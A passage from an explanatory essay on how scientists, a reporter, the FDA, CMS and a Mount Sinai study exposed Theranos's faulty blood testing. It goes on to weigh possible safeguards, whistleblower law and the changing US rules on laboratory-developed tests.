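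Her votes could not replace the directors' reputations either. Shultz, Kissinger and Mattis were a large part of her pitch, and a resignation with stated reasons would have reached the investors who had heard their names. Tevanian's exit did her little harm because he went quietly, and Mattis left late in 2016, when there was little left to protect. Theranos's warning about confidential information may have made a public exit look disloyal, but it is hard to imagine a Delaware judge punishing a director for telling a regulator that patients were getting wrong results.

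All of this depends on a director suspecting something, and most of them didn't. Shultz had the strongest grounds for suspicion, and he had brought in most of the other directors, so they might well have resigned if he had. If all ten outside directors had resigned in November 2013, Holmes would have kept her voting majority, Balwani would have been the only other director, and Theranos would have had $15 million in the bank.

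## Which outside checks worked, and what rules now apply

Holmes's votes gave her power only inside Theranos, so outsiders could examine the company without her consent. Between January 2015 and the summer of 2016, two professors, a newspaper reporter, two federal agencies and a hospital research team did so. Theranos closed its laboratories in October 2016. But this scrutiny began more than a year after Theranos started testing Walgreens customers in September 2013, and after the last investors whose money led to Holmes's convictions had paid in October 2014.

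### Scientists who looked for published evidence

On 5 January 2015 John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies how medical research goes wrong, searched for "Theranos" in PubMed, the main index of medical journals. He found two articles co-written by Theranos employees, neither related to its technology. In *Stealth research*, Ioannidis (2015) contrasted this with the newspapers and magazines that had covered the company. He accepted that journals can be hostile to new ideas, but argued that "stealth research creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted", as BioSpace's *JAMA Questions Theranos's Approach to Science* reported. According to The Stanford Daily, Theranos's lawyers tried to persuade him to recant or soften his criticism, but he declined.

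A few months later, Eleftherios Diamandis, who ran clinical biochemistry at Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto, questioned whether Theranos offered anything new on speed, cost, pain or the delivery of results, according to BioSpace's *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos' Research*. He also objected that nobody independent had evaluated the system. Dark Daily covered the dispute in September 2015, a month before the *Wall Street Journal*'s first report.

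A search that finds no published papers doesn't show that a machine fails, and many honest companies publish little. In 2019 Stanford researchers studied 47 health start-ups that had been valued at more than $1 billion, and 22 of them had no highly cited medical papers, according to Healthcare Dive. An investor who rejected every such company would have turned away nearly half the group. But finding no papers was still a reason to ask for data, and anyone who received the Theranos binder in 2014 could have run the search in a few minutes.

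### The reporter's own blood test

Adam Clapper, the Missouri pathologist, called Carreyrou in February 2015. The professors could say only that the evidence was missing, but Carreyrou had sources who had seen it, including Rosendorff, Cheung and Tyler Shultz.

In *Bad Blood* he also describes having his blood tested by both Theranos and LabCorp in Arizona, which any customer could have done. Theranos flagged four of his results as abnormal that LabCorp reported as normal. LabCorp flagged his cholesterol as high and Theranos did not. One man's results prove very little, but they gave him a specific discrepancy to ask about.

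The company had more leverage over the *Journal* than over most newspapers, because Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned the paper, had invested about $125 million in Theranos. Carreyrou writes that Holmes appealed to Murdoch about the story and that he left the matter to his editors. If he had interfered, this check might have failed too.

### The FDA and the little tube

FDA inspectors were at Theranos from 25 August to 16 September 2015, before the *Journal* published anything about the company. The agency had mostly left laboratory-developed tests alone, but the nanotainer was a manufactured object that Theranos shipped across state lines. KQED's *FDA Says Theranos Has Not Followed Federal Regulations for Medical Device* reports that inspectors found the company "shipping this uncleared medical device" between California, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

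The second set of findings, in the FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2015), concerned how Theranos had designed the device. The company had not validated the design under actual or simulated conditions of use. It had relied on one hazard analysis from February to April 2014 but did not formally release the document until 26 August 2015, the second day of the inspection. Staff drafted another document during the inspection.

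These were inspectors' observations, not a final ruling, and Theranos told Fortune (2015) that it had corrected everything during the inspection or within a week of it. It had nevertheless stopped using the nanotainer for every test except one for herpes. Holmes called this voluntary, but KQED quotes the *Journal*'s report that the company acted under pressure from the FDA.

The FDA ended nearly all of Theranos's fingerstick testing without establishing that any result was wrong. It could have acted sooner, since a Defense Department expert had contacted the agency about the company before the launch.

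### What the laboratory inspectors found

CMS inspected the laboratory both for a routine renewal of its certificate and in response to a complaint. Cheung, a former employee, had written to the agency that September, so the inspectors had an account of what to look for. The regulators who toured the laboratory in 2013 did not.

The inspectors finished their visits on 20 November and received the last records from Theranos on 23 December. In January 2016 CMS told the company that it had failed five basic conditions for running a laboratory. The worst failure, in hematology (tests of blood cells and clotting), put patients in "immediate jeopardy". CMS uses that term when a laboratory's failings have caused serious injury or death, or are likely to at any time, according to the Washington Post's *CMS* (2016). Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reports that only 95 of more than 17,000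 inspected laboratories had failed the hematology condition.

The hematology finding mainly concerned ordinary commercial equipment. In its letter of 18 March 2016, CMS (2016) faulted Theranos for missing calibration records on its blood-count machines and for its quality control on a clotting test. Doctors use that test to set doses of blood thinners, and a wrong result can lead to a bleed or a stroke. *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016) reported that 81 patients received results without adequate quality control over six months. The "immediate jeopardy" finding is therefore better evidence that the laboratory was badly run than that the Edison was faulty.

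The detailed report that CMS released on 31 March 2016 contained the evidence about the Edison. In October 2014, 29% of quality-control checks on Theranos's own devices fell outside the company's limits, according to *Theranos on the Ropes as Scathing Regulatory Report Is Made Public* (Parloff, 2016). That is close to the one in four that Cheung remembered. One hormone test failed 87% of its checks in February 2015, according to BioSpace's *Federal Health Regulators Release Lightly Redacted Theranos Report with More Details*. Stephen Master, a pathologist at Weill Cornell who was not involved, said this was the first data from the instrument that outsiders had seen. By then, Theranos had been using the instrument to test patients for two and a half years.

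CMS also cited Theranos for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, eight months after the launch. Staff had been running control samples, but Theranos could not explain how the laboratory had decided how many to run, how often, or what counted as a pass.

Theranos's written reply to CMS made things worse. The company repeatedly said that it expected no effect on patients, without explaining how it knew. According to one log, staff finished checking a batch of culture medium on 14 January, four days before the batch arrived, and a reviewer had approved the log. Theranos also proposed to void Edison results only from periods when the scatter in ten consecutive control readings exceeded 30% of their average. Under that rule, a machine with 29% scatter would have been acceptable, although about one in three of its readings for a patient whose true value was 100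 would fall below 71 or above 129.

CMS concluded that the reply showed "a lack of understanding of the CLIA requirements". In July it imposed sanctions that shareholders could not have blocked. It revoked the laboratory's certificate, fined the company and barred Holmes from owning or operating a laboratory for at least two years, as FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years* reported.

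### Sixty healthy volunteers

The only published comparison of Theranos with its competitors came from a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. Joel Dudley, its senior author, said the team had hoped to use the technology themselves, because smaller samples would make frequent testing easier. They designed the study in early 2015 and collected the samples that July. The researchers didn't need Theranos's help because the tests were on sale to the public.

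Kidd, Schadt and Dudley (2016), in *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, describe sending 60 healthy adults in Phoenix to Theranos, Quest and LabCorp for the same 22 common tests. BioPharma Dive gives the rates at which each company reported a result outside its normal range:

| Company | Results flagged as abnormal | Flags per person over 22 tests |
|---|---|---|
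| Theranos | 12.2% | 2.7 |
| LabCorp | 8.3% | 1.8 |
| Quest | 7.5% | 1.7 |

Laboratories usually set a normal range to cover 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person taking 22 tests should get about one flag by chance. Theranos gave its customers roughly one more flag than the other two companies did, and it was 12.5 times as likely to return no result.

Some errors made patients look healthier than they were. Total cholesterol results from Theranos averaged 9.3% lower than those from LabCorp and Quest, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Study finds Theranos cholesterol test results differ from LabCorp, Quest*. At that difference, someone with a reading of 210, above the usual limit of 200, would have come out at about 190 and had no reason to see a doctor.

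Theranos objected that the volunteers had given blood from a vein just before the finger prick, which could spoil the second sample. That might explain some of the missing results, but it is hard to see how it would lower cholesterol readings by 9%. A better objection is that none of the three laboratories was known to be right. The companies differed significantly on 15 of the 22 tests, and Dudley said that most of the variation was within clinically accepted ranges. He also said, in Medical Xpress' *Researchers assess accuracy of commercially available lab tests* (2016), that several inaccurate results would have led to wrong medical decisions.

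The study measured the service that customers bought. Its results look mild beside the CMS figures, probably because it hardly tested the Edison, which did not run cholesterol tests or blood counts.

### Six safeguards, tried on Theranos

Each of these checks relied on something Holmes did not control, such as a public index, former employees, an agency's legal powers or a test sold to the public. Most safeguards people propose for companies whose mistakes can injure customers would work earlier, and several would need the company's cooperation. The dates below are the earliest that each could plausibly have exposed a serious problem.

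| Safeguard | Earliest date | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded independent validation before launch | Summer 2013 | Weeks or months of delay |
| Laboratory director reports directly to the board | August 2013 | A few hours of directors' time |
| Staged release | Late 2013 | Slower growth, and a needle for early customers |
| Investors' right to technical data | December 2013 | Slower deals, and some that fall through |
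| Audited accounts for large private companies | Early 2014 | Auditors' fees and some loss of secrecy |
| Protection for staff who report | April 2014 | Time spent on unfounded complaints |

Validation is the strongest of these checks, and it can work with few samples. If outsiders had tested the Edison on 20 blood samples known to be positive for syphilis, it would have missed about seven at the 65% detection rate that Tyler Shultz saw in one run. A test with the 95% detection rate that Theranos's report claimed would miss seven or more in only about one of every 30,000 such trials.

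Blinding alone would not have been enough, because Theranos got around it in proficiency testing. An independent observer would also have had to watch which machine the samples went into. The delay would have been a risk too, since a company as short of cash as Theranos might fail while waiting for proof that its device worked.

Theranos had a staged release of a sort, opening to friends and family first, but Holmes and Balwani decided when to move on. In a better version, an ordinary laboratory would have tested a second sample, taken from a vein, and an outsider would have decided whether the results justified opening more stores. By the defence's count, Theranos handled about 27 patient samples on the Edison in November and December 2013. If one result in ten had been badly wrong, 27 pairs would have had a 94% chance of including at least one. PFM did not pay its $96 million until the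 following February.

Rosendorff was ready to give a warning that August, but direct access to the board would have helped only if he could see all the quality-control data and the directors were willing to believe him over Holmes.

Investors' rights to data have a different weakness, which is that an investor who finds a problem and leaves quietly protects only their own money. PFM could have made its purchase conditional on seeing the Edison's raw control readings and the list of machines in use, and it probably would not have invested. But it would also have signed a confidentiality agreement. Weber and Cullen both lost interest in Theranos years before the launch, and their doubts stayed inside their companies.

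Disclosure rules would make some of that knowledge public. American companies with listed shares must publish audited accounts, but Theranos, valued at $9 billion, did not have to. In *Private Company Lies* (2020), the law professor Elizabeth Pollman points out that federal law already prohibits securities fraud in private companies, but regulators and courts have given them much less attention than public ones. She argues for more public oversight and enforcement. Audited accounts would have exposed the false revenue claims, which might have kept PFM or the 2014 families from investing. They would have revealed nothing about the syphilis tests, so patients would have benefited only if Theranos had run out of money as a result.

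### Protection for people who report

Cheung resigned in April 2014 and complained to CMS 17 months later. If she had complained when she left, inspectors might have arrived before RDV and Mosley invested. Tyler Shultz had not named the company to New York officials, so they did not know which laboratory to inspect.

The main federal whistleblower protections were written with shareholders in mind. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 mostly covers staff at companies with publicly traded securities. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court limited its protection against retaliation to people who have reported to the SEC. That protection does not cover a laboratory worker who complains only to her chief executive or only to CMS. The SEC also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting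 it, and has enforced that rule against private firms.

California gave Cheung and Shultz more protection, because since the start of 2014 its labour code has covered employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a manager, not just to the government. But that law mainly punishes retaliation by an employer, such as a sacking, and both of them had resigned. Theranos then threatened to sue over its trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 now gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, though former employees who talked to a journalist did as much as anything to expose Theranos.

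### The rule on laboratory tests that came and went

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have treated laboratory-developed tests as medical devices. The agency planned to end its hands-off policy toward these tests in five stages, starting in May 2025. Once fully in force, the rule would have required a company like Theranos to show the FDA evidence for many of its tests before selling them.

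Laboratories sued over the FDA's rule, and Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for eastern Texas annulled it on 31 March 2025 (Papagiannopoulos, *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*). He held that the FDA had exceeded its authority. The agency didn't appeal, and it restored the old wording on 19 September 2025. Clinical Lab Products calls this a return to "enforcement discretion", the policy under which Theranos launched.

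Opponents of the rule had a serious argument about cost. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), from an association of blood banks and transfusion specialists, says the rule could have burdened laboratories, held back innovation and compromised patient care. Cook-Deegan and colleagues cite a count of 175,000 genetic tests on the American market, up from about 74,000 in 2018. Many come from hospital and university laboratories that could not afford a federal review of each test.

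So a new company could do much of what Theranos did in 2013. It would need a CLIA certificate and its own validation data, but inspectors would usually see the data only after patients had started receiving results. It would still need FDA clearance for a new collection tube like the nanotainer, because the ruling concerned tests that laboratories perform, not the equipment they buy or ship.

CLIA may change. On 16 July 2026 CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for comments on the regulations, including how laboratories should validate tests the FDA has not reviewed, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine, noted that the request proposed no specific changes. The comment period closed on 14 September.

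The physician Kaitlin Sundling, citing the American Society for Clinical Pathology, expects the eventual proposal to loosen the rules. In *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, Sundling (2026) urged readers to oppose such a change and to ask for stronger enforcement and an end to the loopholes in the oversight of laboratory-developed tests. She also wants the government to reinstate its outside advisory committee on CLIA.

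The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), whose members develop many such tests, told CMS that the existing combination of CLIA, accreditation and qualified directors has produced safe and effective testing, citing a decade or more of excellent proficiency test results. Those results are good evidence about laboratories that run the blind samples on the same equipment they use for patients, but they can't reveal a laboratory that uses different equipment for the two, as Theranos did.

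### The next blood-testing company

In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Holmes's partner, Billy Evans, was raising money for Haemanthus, a start-up that planned to examine blood, saliva and urine with lasers. He had raised a few million dollars, mostly from friends and family, and was seeking about $50 million more. The venture capitalist Jim Breyer told the newspaper he had turned Haemanthus down for many of the same reasons he had twice turned down Theranos.

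Other investors may simply have been put off by the connection with Holmes. That is understandable, but a judgement about Holmes is no better evidence about the lasers than Kissinger's admiration for her was about the Edison. Haemanthus replied publicly that Holmes had no role in the company and that people were right to be sceptical. It planned to start with tests for pets.
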